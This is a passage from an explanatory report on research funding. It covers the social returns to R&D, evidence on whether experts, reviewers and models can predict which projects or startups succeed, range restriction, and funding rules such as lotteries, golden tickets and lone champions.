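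At $50,000 per award, an increase of 11.4 percentage points means spending about $440,000 for each extra company that won a military contract. The estimate is imprecise, so the real cost could be much higher or lower. The $440,000 also excludes the second-stage awards of $300,000 to $2 million that some winners later received.

Open competitions attracted younger companies and more companies from places such as Silicon Valley, which might explain the better results. Howell and colleagues tested this with 507 companies that had applied for a set topic before entering an open competition. Among them, winning an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points, but the effect on venture capital was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for company characteristics. They also found that awards on set topics with looser wording led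 to more and better patents than awards on narrow ones. Under their most cautious assumptions, hidden differences between applicants could explain about half of the gap in military contracts and venture capital.

This is good evidence that a funder can do better by letting applicants choose the problem. It is much weaker evidence about risk, because an open competition doesn't have to attract risky proposals. The Air Force encouraged companies to adapt products they were already developing for civilian customers, and this may be safer than inventing a new coating to a military specification. (One of the researchers, Jason Rathje, works for the Air Force, and another, Sabrina Howell, did the research as an unpaid government employee.)

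The outcomes are also a poor measure of how large the successes were. Anduril, a military technology company, won its first government contract in an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023. The main analysis counts it the same as a company with one small contract. Howell and colleagues got similar results using the logarithm of dollar amounts, but taking logarithms reduces the influence of the largest winners. Anduril already had venture backing, so it might have succeeded without the $50,000.

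### What research is worth to society

Contracts, patents and citations don't measure how much better off research makes people. Economists have estimated this for individual inventions. For example, Griliches found in 1958 that research on hybrid corn had returned about $7 for every dollar spent. But researchers rarely study inventions that failed, so the average return across such studies is probably too high.

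Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid this problem by comparing all American spending on research and development with all the economic growth that results. The spending includes the failures. Their formula for the benefit of each dollar is

(g / r) / (x / y).

Here g is the yearly growth in income per person, x / y is the share of national income spent on research and development, and r is the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed.

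If the United States stopped all research for a year and then resumed the same projects, it would save one year of research spending, or 2.7% of national income. But every later discovery would arrive a year late, so income in each future year would be 1.8% lower than it would otherwise have been. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent loss is worth 0.018 / 0.05 = 0.36, or 36% of one year's income. Each dollar of research therefore brings 0.36 / 0.027 = $13.30 in benefits.

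This calculation assumes that growth in income per person would stop without research, that the benefits arrive immediately and that research is the only cost. Jones and Summers relax these assumptions.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | $13.30 |
| Discount rate of 7% | $9.50 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
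| Cost includes net private investment in equipment and buildings | $5.30 |
| Cost includes all investment that raises capital per worker | $4.00 |

Other changes raise the estimate, because national income leaves out most of the value of longer lives and official statistics tend to understate improvements in products. Jones and Summers consider $5 conservative and think $10 or even $20 is plausible. They write that it is hard to get below $4 even with very conservative assumptions.

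Combining their corrections can bring the benefit below $4, though. If half of all growth would have happened without any investment, and the cost includes all the extra capital, the benefit falls to $2.00. With a discount rate of 7% as well, it falls to about $1.40. The benefit is still larger than the cost, so research as a whole very probably pays off for society, even counting the failures.

The average return on research and development doesn't show whether the boldest projects pay off. About 63% of recent American research and development spending went on developing or improving specific products and processes, 20% on applied research and 17% on basic research. If bold projects received 10% of the money and the average benefit were $5 per dollar, the bold projects could return anything from nothing (if the other 90% of spending returned $5.56 per dollar) to $50 per dollar (if the other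 90% returned nothing). Jones and Summers leave open which kinds of research are most valuable.

A funder also needs to know what an extra dollar would achieve, which may be less than the average because additional scientists may duplicate existing work and the easiest discoveries may already be gone. Using models of economic growth, Jones and Summers estimate that an extra dollar returns between $3.70 and $11.40, depending on how quickly additional effort becomes less productive. These estimates cover research of every kind, so they aren't evidence for choosing bold projects over safe ones either.

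Jones and Summers also argue that if nobody can predict which projects will succeed, extra projects should do about as well as existing ones. This is reasonable if the extra projects are of the same kind. But if a funder moves money from ordinary projects to bold ones, the average result of its existing projects may no longer apply.

Calculating separate average returns for bold and ordinary research would require dividing the benefits between them, which is often impossible. Satellite navigation depends on general relativity, and ride-hailing apps like Uber depend on satellite navigation. Nobody can say how much of the value of an Uber ride comes from the physics, how much from the satellites and how much from the app.

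## Can experts tell in advance which bets will win?

Experts can often separate weak ideas from promising ones, but they are much worse at ranking the promising ones. In a Canadian programme for inventors, where experts did unusually well, 70% of the ideas they rated favourably still never reached the market. In a large Nigerian business competition, the judges' scores barely predicted which businesses would do well.

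### One venture firm's scores

A fair test needs forecasts recorded before anyone knew the result. Kerr and colleagues obtained such forecasts from the large, successful venture firm described earlier, whose partners had scored each startup when they first invested in it.

The correlation between those scores and the multiples the investments later returned was 0.1, which means the scores accounted for 1% of the variation in those multiples. The startups that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed or did moderately well.

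All of these startups had already passed the firm's own selection, and nobody knows how the partners would have scored the ones they turned down, so this result doesn't prove the partners were guessing. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015) argue in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* that data on funded companies alone can't show how well investors judge everything they see.

### Why a useful score can look useless

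Suppose a funder scores every applicant, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later results. If scores and results both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, each result is half the score plus luck, and luck has a variance of 0.75. The score contributes the remaining 0.5² = 0.25, or 25% of the variance in results.

Now suppose the funder backs only the top tenth of applicants by score. Their scores are all high, so the variance of the scores falls from 1 to about 0.17, while luck varies as much as before. The score then contributes 0.25 × 0.17 = 0.04 to a total variance of about 0.79, or only 5%. The correlation between score and outcome among the funded projects is the square root of that share, about 0.23.

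Statisticians call this range restriction. It gets stronger as the funder becomes more selective.

| Projects with known results | Correlation between score and result |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.50 |
| Top half by score | 0.33 |
| Top tenth | 0.23 |
| Top hundredth | 0.18 |

The score is still just as useful for choosing among all applicants. A project in the top tenth by score has about a 32% chance of finishing in the top tenth by result, compared with 10% for a project chosen at random. The low correlation means only that the funder would gain little by using the same score again to choose among the projects it funded.

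If the venture firm had backed the top tenth of startups by score, its correlation of 0.1 would correspond to about 0.24 among all the startups it considered. If it had backed the top hundredth, the correlation would be about 0.31, which would still leave about 90% of the variation unexplained. These estimates are rough because venture returns don't follow a bell curve and the partners probably didn't choose by score alone.

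### Ratings of inventors' ideas

Range restriction matters less when experts rate every applicant and researchers also follow up the ideas the experts disliked. The Canadian programme that supplied the data on inventors' returns allows this kind of test. For a fee of about $185, an analyst spent five to seven hours judging an idea on 37 criteria, such as its likely profitability and the cost of tooling, mostly without speaking to the inventor. A group of analysts then agreed on an overall grade from A (recommended for development) to E (stop).

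Åstebro and Koehler (2007) compared the grades with the ideas' actual outcomes in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*. They counted an idea as having reached the market if it earned any sales revenue, even if the inventor lost money on it.

| Grade | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
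| A | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

In the earlier period, the experts' grades ranked the ideas well, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.81. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful idea had a better grade than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Random grades would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

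Range restriction lowers the AUC here too. It falls to about 0.70 among ideas graded A to C, and to about 0.53 among those graded B or C, so someone who saw only the B and C ideas would conclude that the experts had hardly any skill.

Åstebro and Koehler report that, if grades of A, B and C count as forecasts of success, the experts forecast 79% of ideas correctly in the first period and 81% in the second. Predicting failure every time would have been correct for about 89% and 91% of ideas, but would have identified no successes. The experts' accuracy rose slightly even though they became worse at identifying successes. They gave good grades to 45 of the 60 successful ideas in the first period but only 14 of 40 in the second, and the AUC fell to about 0.60.

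The experts also seem to have been too optimistic. In the first period they gave good grades to 26% of ideas, but only 11% reached the market. Åstebro and Koehler think the analysts focused on the details of each idea and neglected the base rate. This is plausible, although the analysts gave grades, not probabilities. When asked, the senior analyst expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed commercially, which was close to the actual rate.

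A bad grade might lead an inventor to give up, which would make the experts look better at predicting than they were. Åstebro and Koehler cite an estimate that this effect was small.

### Mentors at MIT

MIT's Venture Mentoring Service gives free advice to people connected with the university who have an idea for a company. When someone joins, the service sends a short summary of the idea to all its mentors, usually more than 100 experienced founders and executives. Without meeting the entrepreneur, each mentor decides whether to offer help. The average mentor volunteers for fewer than 5% of ideas, so the number of volunteers works as a forecast of an idea's success.

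The test is unusually clean because popular ideas get little extra help or encouragement. The entrepreneurs don't find out how many mentors volunteered, and each starts with only two to four, however many were interested.

Scott and colleagues followed 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012, and 22.4% of them went on to earn regular revenue. Ventures that drew one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 3.8 percentage points more likely to succeed, or about 26% instead of 22%. The difference is real but small for anyone choosing a single venture.

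The mentors' interest predicted success in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, particularly for ventures that came out of academic research or had applied for patents. The researchers found no sign that mentors could pick winners in consumer products, websites or business software. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) found the same split in a version of the study with 537 ventures and 251 experts.

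The summaries may have left out what matters most in software. They described the product, which a software company can change several times, and said little about the founders. An investor who met the founders might do better. Still, the partners at the venture firm presumably had met the founders of their companies, and many of the most famous venture successes, including Google, are web companies.

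Specialists did not do noticeably better. Much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. Experience may still help, because only a few mentors had it in any given industry, and a forecast based on a few opinions is noisy. The researchers think the mentors did well mainly because there were many of them with different backgrounds.

### A business competition in Nigeria

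The least encouraging result comes from YouWiN!, a Nigerian competition that attracted 23,844 applicants in 2011 and gave 1,200 of them an average of almost $50,000 each. After a first screening, 4,517 applicants submitted business plans averaging 13,000 words. The judges, who knew Nigerian business well, spent 30 to 45 minutes on a typical plan and scored it out of 100.

The organisers chose 480 winners by score and 720 at random from the other semi-finalists. McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, checked on the businesses three years later. They analysed winners and non-winners separately because the money itself helped businesses survive and grow. Among the non-winners, the scores did not predict survival, employment, sales or profits. Among the winners, higher scores went with slightly more employees, but this link was no longer statistically significant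 once the researchers controlled for grant size.

The plans and the businesses differed enough to tell apart. Winners' scores ranged from 30 to 91. Among winners still in business, one at the 90th percentile for profit earned 100 times as much as one at the 10th.

Range restriction probably explains some of this, since the first round had removed three-quarters of applicants, but it can't easily explain all of it. The winners came from roughly the top half of the plans by score. If the correlation between scores and results was 0.5 among all the plans, it should still have been about 0.33 in the top half. The correlation with the number of employees, the outcome that the scores predicted best, was probably below 0.15.

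Among non-winners, a forecast based only on the applicant's answers to 12 visual puzzles testing abstract reasoning correctly predicted whether the business would survive 67.1% of the time. Forecasts based on the judges' scores did no better than assuming that every business would survive, which was right 58.8% of the time.

### Scores for research grants

Science funders rarely learn what rejected projects would have achieved, so most tests of their reviewers have the same weakness as the venture firm's data. NIH ranks grant applications by percentile, where 0 is the best score. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 found that a score about 10 points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. The analysis controlled for the field, the year and the applicant's past record, so the reviewers seem to have known something they could not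 have learned from a list of publications.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. It covered only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. The scores predicted whether a grant would get more citations than the median with an AUC of 0.54, and they accounted for about 1% of the variation. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

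The two findings are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' sample, grants received 9.6 more citations on average for each point of improvement in score, or 96 more for a 10-point improvement. Some of this difference may reflect changes in citation habits over the years. But individual grants typically differed from the average for their score by about 600 citations. A funder with thousands of grants can benefit from an average difference of 96 citations, but it is very little help in predicting which of two particular grants will do better.

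Fang and colleagues increased range restriction by leaving out grants with worse scores. This was reasonable for their purpose, because NIH's hardest decisions are between good applications. If NIH could fund only half of the grants in their sample and chose by score, a grant from the more cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that a study of 6,873 grants from NIH's heart institute found an even weaker relation. The AUC for predicting which grants would lead to a paper in the most-cited tenth was 0.52. This means that when a grant that produced such a paper was compared with one that didn't, the first had the better score only about 52% of the time.

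An economic stimulus law allowed the institute to fund 165 projects that it would normally have rejected. Wang reports that these projects had about the same citation impact per dollar as 458 projects that met the usual standard. The comparison was not precise enough to prove that the two groups were equally good, but it suggests that scores near the cut-off are poor predictors of impact.

Other funders' reviewers have predicted success better. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) found a moderate correlation between review scores and citations among 227 funded projects. These were 11% of the 2,063 applications, and the correlation would probably have been higher among all applicants.

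Part of the problem is that reviewers disagree, so an application's score depends on who reviews it and can't predict much. In Australia, 59% of 620 funded grants could have missed out with different reviewers, according to an analysis that Wang cites. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have received money regardless of who reviewed them.

Wang tested reviewers' scores on rejected work, using 10,625 papers that a leading computer science conference had turned down. Many such papers later appear elsewhere, so their citations can be counted. The rejected papers with the best average scores later got more citations than a random selection would have. This is good evidence that reviewers' scores contain some information even about work they reject. However, judging a finished paper is easier than judging a proposal, and Wang could verify citations for only about 70% of the papers.

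### Do funders back the topics that take off?

A funder could be poor at ranking single projects and still be good at choosing fields. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) tested this for eight funders. For each funder and each year from 2017 to 2022, the study took the biomedical topics that appeared in the most grants, up to a limit of 20. A topic counted as taking off if the number of papers published on it per year at least tripled from the year before it was chosen to three years after, and reached 100.

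| Funder | Most-funded topics that took off | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation | 35.8% | 27.8–44.7% |
| European Commission | 35.8% | 27.8–44.7% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 34.8% | 22.7–49.2% |
| Wellcome | 28.8% | 21.2–37.9% |
| French National Research Agency | 27.4% | 20.1–36.3% |
| US National Science Foundation | 25.8% | 18.8–34.3% |
| NIH | 20.8% | 14.5–28.9% |
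| Gates Foundation | 20.8% | 14.1–29.4% |
| **Random choice** | **22.3%** | – |

Only the British funder and the European Commission did clearly better than chance. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's result is based on 46 topic choices, one of which was counted as a success because the topic was mistakenly matched to a county of the same name.

Random choice was a demanding comparison, though, because it drew only from topics that a detection tool had already selected as promising. About 22% of those topics took off, compared with only 1.4% of all topics in the database. The comparison therefore doesn't count a funder's success in avoiding thousands of stagnant topics, which is another case of range restriction.

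The study also measures only growth in publications. A topic can grow because it is fashionable, or because funders paid for more papers about it. A funder may have good reasons to spend most on a large, established field, such as heart disease, that has little room to triple. The matching relied on exact names, so it missed grants that described a topic in other words.

Gracia has a financial interest in Loxyn, a French company that sells lists of topics from the detection tool. The study reports that 70.8% of the tool's own choices took off, but Gracia developed the tool already knowing the past results and has not published how it works. The tool may be able to spot growing topics without being able to pick winners within them. In a test on 125 drug molecules, the strength of its early signal predicted which would survive no better than a coin toss (AUC 0.496).

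### Can computer models do better?

Simple formulas have often matched or beaten experts. Åstebro and Koehler describe a test in which 51 venture capitalists judged early-stage projects. A formula that weighted every criterion equally was right 60% of the time, and only one of the investors did as well. In the Canadian data, a formula that used four of the 37 criteria ranked ideas about as well as the experts did.

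The model's accuracy fell from 80.5% on the ideas used to build it to 66.2% on later ones. *The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics* reports that a different model, which counts an idea's good and bad ratings separately, correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes in later data. About one idea in ten succeeds, so predicting failure every time would probably have been more accurate than either model.

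More data and more complex methods didn't help much in Nigeria. McKenzie and Sansone trained three machine-learning methods on 566 facts about each applicant and tested them on businesses left out of the training data. The methods predicted survival correctly 60% to 66% of the time, no better than the puzzle test alone. The best models identified only about 20% of the businesses that ended up in the top tenth, twice the share expected from picking a tenth of the businesses at random. That improvement could still be valuable to an investor who depends on rare winners.

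Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are harder to test because their training text may include the outcomes they are asked to predict. Text from 2025, for example, may report that a startup founded in 2020 went bankrupt. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2020 doesn't remove that information, and hiding the company's name may not help if the product is recognisable. The model could then score well by recalling outcomes rather than predicting them.

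Two benchmarks from 2026 divide their evidence strictly by date, according to Gracia. PreScience covers scientific forecasting in general, and ForeSci tests whether AI agents can judge where AI research is heading. A date limit works only if it applies to the model's training data as well as to the documents the model receives during the test. Gracia also notes that these benchmarks use past events, so they are weaker evidence than forecasts that researchers seal before anyone knows the outcome.

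The same mistake can happen without a language model. While testing a new version of the detection tool, Gracia found that it was evaluating topics from 2021 using data up to 2025. That data included the later decline in papers about COVID-19. Without the later data, the new version did much worse than the old one. By October 2026, Gracia had sealed six lists of forecasts, including one from the flawed version and two from the exact version that scored 70.8%. The results are due in early 2029 and early 2030.

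## Do reviewers turn down good ideas because they are unusual?

Reviewers give the most novel proposals lower scores, and NIH renews its riskier grants less often than its safer ones. It is harder to tell whether these decisions are wrong, because hardly anyone finds out what rejected projects would have achieved. In a large test on rejected papers, choosing the ones a single reviewer was enthusiastic about did no better than a lottery, although letting one enthusiast overrule the panel is a popular remedy.

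### Inaccuracy and bias

A panel can reject a good unusual idea because its reviewers' scores contain random errors or because they are biased. Random errors make some scores too high and others too low, so they tend to cancel out when more people review the proposal. Adding reviewers doesn't correct bias, because biased scores are wrong in the same direction on average.

Suppose a funder backs every proposal whose reviewers' scores average at least 7 out of 10. The table shows the chance of funding for a good proposal that deserves an 8 and a mediocre one that deserves a 6. The average score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in the first and third rows, and 1 point in the second. In the third row, reviewers also take off a point because the proposal is unusual.

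| Panel | Deserves 8 | Deserves 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 98% | 2% |
| Less accurate | 84% | 16% |
| Fairly accurate but biased | 50% | almost 0% |

If unusual ideas are merely harder to judge, reviewers will reject some good ones and approve some mediocre ones. Four times as many reviewers would halve the random error and make the less accurate panel as good as the first, but the biased panel would still reject the good proposal half the time.

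Random error therefore can't explain why a whole group of proposals gets lower scores on average. The cause could be bias, or the proposals could be worse.

### An experiment with randomly assigned reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment at an American medical school that was about to give out grants for research on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 of the school's leading researchers and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals. The reviewers worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals. They scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, producing 2,130 scores in total.

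A librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised the scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored poorly. On a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one, after adjusting for its field, its length and the author's record.

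Reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, which suggests that novel proposals weren't simply harder to judge. Boudreau and colleagues think experts misread ideas outside what they know. However, the experiment assigned reviewers at random but didn't randomise the novelty of the proposals, and it didn't track what the proposals led to. The researchers accept that very novel proposals might be worse on average.

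The random assignment does give strong evidence that reviewers are harsher about work close to their own. The closest experts scored the same proposal about one point lower than the most distant ones did, perhaps because specialists notice more flaws. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places. A very unusual proposal may therefore lose points for its novelty but regain some if none of its reviewers knows the subject well.

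Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues found a similar pattern at a large professional services firm. Moderately novel projects received the largest share of the money they had asked for, and very novel ones did worse.

### Choosing projects inside a drug company

Even an organisation that asks for bold ideas can favour safe ones. Krieger and Nanda (2021), in *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, studied a programme that a global drug company set up to find breakthroughs, because its leaders thought the company's scientists were too quick to reject risky projects. Twelve teams presented their ideas online, and employees scored them from 1 to 5 on transformational potential, breadth of use, feasibility, time to a first prototype, and the quality of the team. The company told the employees that transformational potential had triple weight, and that feasibility and team quality had double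 weight.

At the end of each session, participants divided an imaginary $100 among the four projects they had just seen, with their own weighted totals on the screen. The 61 people who did this gave a project about $9.50 less than its total and rank predicted if they had scored it 5 for transformational potential and 1 for timescale. That is 38% of the $25 an average project received. They gave more than predicted to projects that looked practical but less important. *Scoring and Funding Breakthrough Ideas* (Krieger, Nanda and colleagues, 2022), the revised version of the paper, describes this as giving execution more weight than the company wanted.

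The employees may have been right to depart from the company's formula. Adding up scores lets great potential make up for a tiny chance of success, but the expected payoff depends on multiplying the two. Scores of 5 and 1 add up to 6, and so do 3 and 3, but the products are 5 and 9. These scores aren't probabilities or dollar values, though, so this doesn't prove that the employees were right.

The study has no data on how the projects turned out. The committee that awarded the actual funding seems to have been bolder than the employees, since one of the four projects it funded ranked ninth in the employees' overall scores but third for transformational potential.

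### Which health grants NIH renews

In the largest study of risk in grant review, Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 funding cycles of NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. A cycle usually lasts three or four years, after which the scientist can apply for a renewal, and 45.2% of cycles were renewed. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers each cycle produced. The table compares renewal rates for the top and bottom tenths of each measure, adjusted for the scientist, the institution, the year and the review committee.

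| Measure | What counts as risky | Fall in renewal rate | Fall after also adjusting for publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Some papers have far more citations than others | 9.5 points (20.5%) | 4.3 points |
| Disruption | Later research cites a paper but not the earlier work it built on | 11.1 points (24.4%) | 4.6 points |
| Pivoting | The scientist had not worked on these combinations of topics in the previous five years | 6.9 points (15.2%) | 9.2 points |
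| Standing out | Others funded through the same committee do not propose these combinations of topics | 4.0 points (9.5%) | 3.0 points |

The last column adjusts for how many papers the scientist published and how prominent the journals were. This adjustment more than halves the gaps for extreme outcomes and disruption, so some of the apparent penalty for risk may reflect reviewers' judgement of productivity. But taking a risk can itself affect what a scientist manages to publish, in which case the adjustment hides part of the penalty.

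The penalty for pivoting, a lower chance of renewal, was about the same when the scientist had announced the change of topic in the original proposal and reviewers had approved it.

NIH was more likely to renew grants that had produced novel papers, meaning papers that used combinations of keywords that had first appeared within the previous three years. This advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. NIH's reviewers could reward novelty without taking much of a risk because the scientists had already published novel results. Reviewers in the medical school experiment, whose results seem to contradict this finding, were judging untested plans.

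The study shows only correlations. It covers only applications that NIH had already funded once, so it can't show whether NIH rejects risky proposals at the start. It also leaves out grants that produced no papers, which probably include some of the worst failures. Some scientists may never have sought renewal, although Azoulay and Greenblatt think most applied. In the sample, 35.9% of grants won renewal, close to the 34.5% of renewal applications that NIH funded in 2015, so few scientists can have chosen not to apply.

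### Is the penalty too large?

Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that some penalty is reasonable. Scientists may be too optimistic about their own projects, and a higher bar can screen out projects that would fail without teaching anyone anything. Public funders also answer to politicians, who may prefer steady progress to many failures and an occasional major success. A bold project that failed can look the same as a bad idea, since neither leaves a paper, a patent or a product.

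Azoulay and Greenblatt still think NIH's penalty may be too large, partly because it is steeper where reviewers have the least information. Among the less novel half of grants, a 10-percentage-point higher share of new topic combinations was associated with a 1.6-point lower chance of renewal. In the more novel half, the chance was 2.5 points lower. On most measures, risk was also associated with a larger drop in renewal for new investigators than for established ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that a funder should be most willing to explore when the value of success is hardest to predict. However, a scientist who moves into an area that is new to everyone may also be more likely to fail, and the data can't show whether the steeper penalty reflects that risk or excessive caution by reviewers.

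Their other evidence comes from patents. Among renewed grants, papers from the most disruptive tenth received about 115% more patent citations than papers from the middle of the range. The advantage was about 46% for extreme outcomes and 36% for pivoting, while the difference for standing out could have been due to chance. Adjusting for publications eliminated the advantage for extreme outcomes but not for disruption or pivoting.

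The reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination. If risky grants do better than safe ones after passing the same review, reviewers may have held them to a higher standard. But risky grants can also do better when the standard is the same. Suppose the values of safe projects are spread evenly from 4 to 6, those of risky projects are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and reviewers correctly accept every project worth more than 5. The accepted safe projects are then worth 5.5 on average and the accepted risky ones 7.5. A better test would compare risky and safe grants that barely won renewal, but the public data don't include the scores needed to find them.

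### A second look at 120 rejected proposals

NIH also has special programmes for risky research, but in 2021 they made only 106 awards, equal to 1.4% of its standard research grants that year. One of them, the Transformative Research Award, was funding 8 to 12 of the 150 to 300 proposals it received each year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, suspected that good ideas were going unfunded. It invited scientists whom NIH had turned down in 2016 to send it the same proposals, and 120 did, more than half of that year's applicants.

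Open Philanthropy funded four of them, for a total of $10.8 million. The largest grant, $6.4 million, paid for a trial in dogs of a vaccine meant to prevent many kinds of cancer. The others went to research on protein sequencing, viral proteins that imitate human ones, and organ regeneration.

The foundation's advisers and NIH's reviewers hardly agreed. Of the proposals that passed the advisers' first round, 44% had also passed NIH's first stage. If the two groups had similar tastes, that share should have been higher among the advisers' final 15, but it was 40%. The advisers also gave blind ratings to the 12 proposals that NIH had funded. The average was 3.6 out of 5. A quarter of the 12 got a low rating from only one adviser, and the rest got none.

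This is good evidence that the choice of reviewers matters, but it can't show which group was right. The four grants may also undercount the good ideas that NIH missed, because Open Philanthropy had its own priorities and turned down other proposals that its advisers found very interesting.

The advisers were surprised that many of the proposals seemed about as novel as ordinary ones. Open Philanthropy suspects that scientists tone down their ideas to get them past a panel. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey consistent with this, in which 78% of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a private programme, said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies did not constrain them. If scientists do censor themselves, studies of submitted proposals will miss part of the problem, and changing how panels vote will help only if applicants hear about the change and believe it.

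### Lotteries, golden tickets and directors' discretion

When reviewers can't reliably rank the proposals near the cut-off, a funder can choose by lottery among those that are good enough. Wang describes a scheme at the Health Research Council of New Zealand in which reviewers screen the applications and a random draw picks the winners. Applicants favour the draw by about two to one. The draw gives unusual and ordinary proposals the same chance, but reviewers can still exclude unusual ones beforehand. A lottery also discards any useful information in the reviewers' scores.

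A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given one to each reviewer in one of its programmes since 2017, and NSF's budget request for 2027 proposes trials. In part of a Swiss funding call that Wang examined, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who rated them above the funding line, so reviewers would have plenty of chances to use a ticket. The published study of Villum's programme relied on interviews and surveys about how grant holders saw risk, so it can't show whether the tickets led to better research.

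At ARPA-E, programme directors choose which proposals to fund and can overrule the reviewers. Wang cites a study by Goldstein and Kearney, which found that the directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or described as creative. The projects they chose did not perform significantly worse in the short term. This suggests that the directors' choices did little harm, but it doesn't show that they produced more major successes.

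### One champion or a majority

Some venture firms use a similar rule for all their early deals. *Catching outliers*, by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, describes investment committees at major firms that need only one partner to champion an early-stage investment but require a majority for later ones. The firms say this helps them find outliers. In the paper's model, each partner sees different features of a startup, and the best startups are outstanding in some ways and flawed in others. A majority might reject them, which is very costly if a few winners make most of the money.

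An invented example shows when such a rule helps. A firm looks at 1,000 startups, ten of which will be huge successes. Each of its five partners, judging independently, has a 30% chance of liking a future success and a 10% chance of liking any other startup.

| | One supporter is enough | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Huge successes backed | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Other startups backed | 405 | 8.5 |
| Successes as a share of all investments | 2% | 16% |

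A firm using the single-supporter rule would back five times as many successes as one using the majority rule, but also nearly 50 times as many other startups. If each investment costs the same and the other startups return half the money invested in them, the firm would earn more in total only if the successes return more than about 31 times the investment. It would also need money for over 400 investments. A firm that could afford only ten, chosen at random from the startups that passed, would get 0.2 successes on average with the single-supporter rule and 1.6 with the majority rule. Letting each partner approve only one startup alone, as with a golden ticket, would help if partners could tell which of their favourites was best.

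Fitzgerald and Ray's study of a venture accelerator also found a trade-off. According to Hacamo (2025), consensus among judges was better at identifying good startups on average, while a lone champion may be better at finding the outliers. Judges who worked alone gave higher scores to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or school, but this largely disappeared when they worked in groups. A lone champion may therefore be reacting to the founder's background rather than to something the other judges missed.

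The venture firm NextView writes in *Consensus by Construction* that its best investments over 15 years were either loved by everybody or believed in by one or two partners while the others were lukewarm or negative. This is weak evidence without a count of the investments that only one or two partners believed in and that failed.

### Testing lone enthusiasm on rejected papers

Wang tested the idea behind golden tickets in September 2026, using the 10,625 rejected conference papers described earlier. Wang used several rules to choose which of them the conference would have added if it could have accepted 10% more papers each year, then compared their citations over about two years with those of a random selection. The results are in percentile points, so a gain of 5 could mean moving from the 50th percentile of that year's submissions to the 55th.

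A paper ranked high on lone enthusiasm if its best score was far above its second-best, after adjusting for the panel's average and the number of reviewers. A paper with scores of 8, 3 and 3 would rank higher on this measure than a paper with three scores of 5, even though its average is lower.

| How to choose the extra papers | Gain over a lottery | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
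| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Lone enthusiasm | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing papers by their average score did better than choosing them by one reviewer's enthusiasm, by 7.75 points (confidence interval 4.35 to 11.09). Choosing by the highest single score worked nearly as well as the average, but mainly because papers with one very good score tend to have good averages too. When Wang adjusted for the average, the advantage of a high single score disappeared. In 698 pairs of papers with the same average, having at least one reviewer who thought the paper good enough to accept made a difference of only 0.2 points.

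The biomedical researchers in the experiment by Carson and colleagues preferred to fund disputed projects, but disputed papers here did at best slightly better than a random selection.

A funder with extra money should therefore probably start with the next proposals on its list, unless it has good reason to think that lone supporters know something their scores don't show. They might, because a score gap is only a stand-in for a golden ticket, and a reviewer who could rescue just one proposal might choose more carefully than one who is only giving scores.

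Citations to papers are also an imperfect guide to what grants would achieve. One person's special knowledge could matter more for judging a plan than for judging a finished paper. The test can't measure the effect of funding, because it uses papers that already exist, while a rejected project may never happen.

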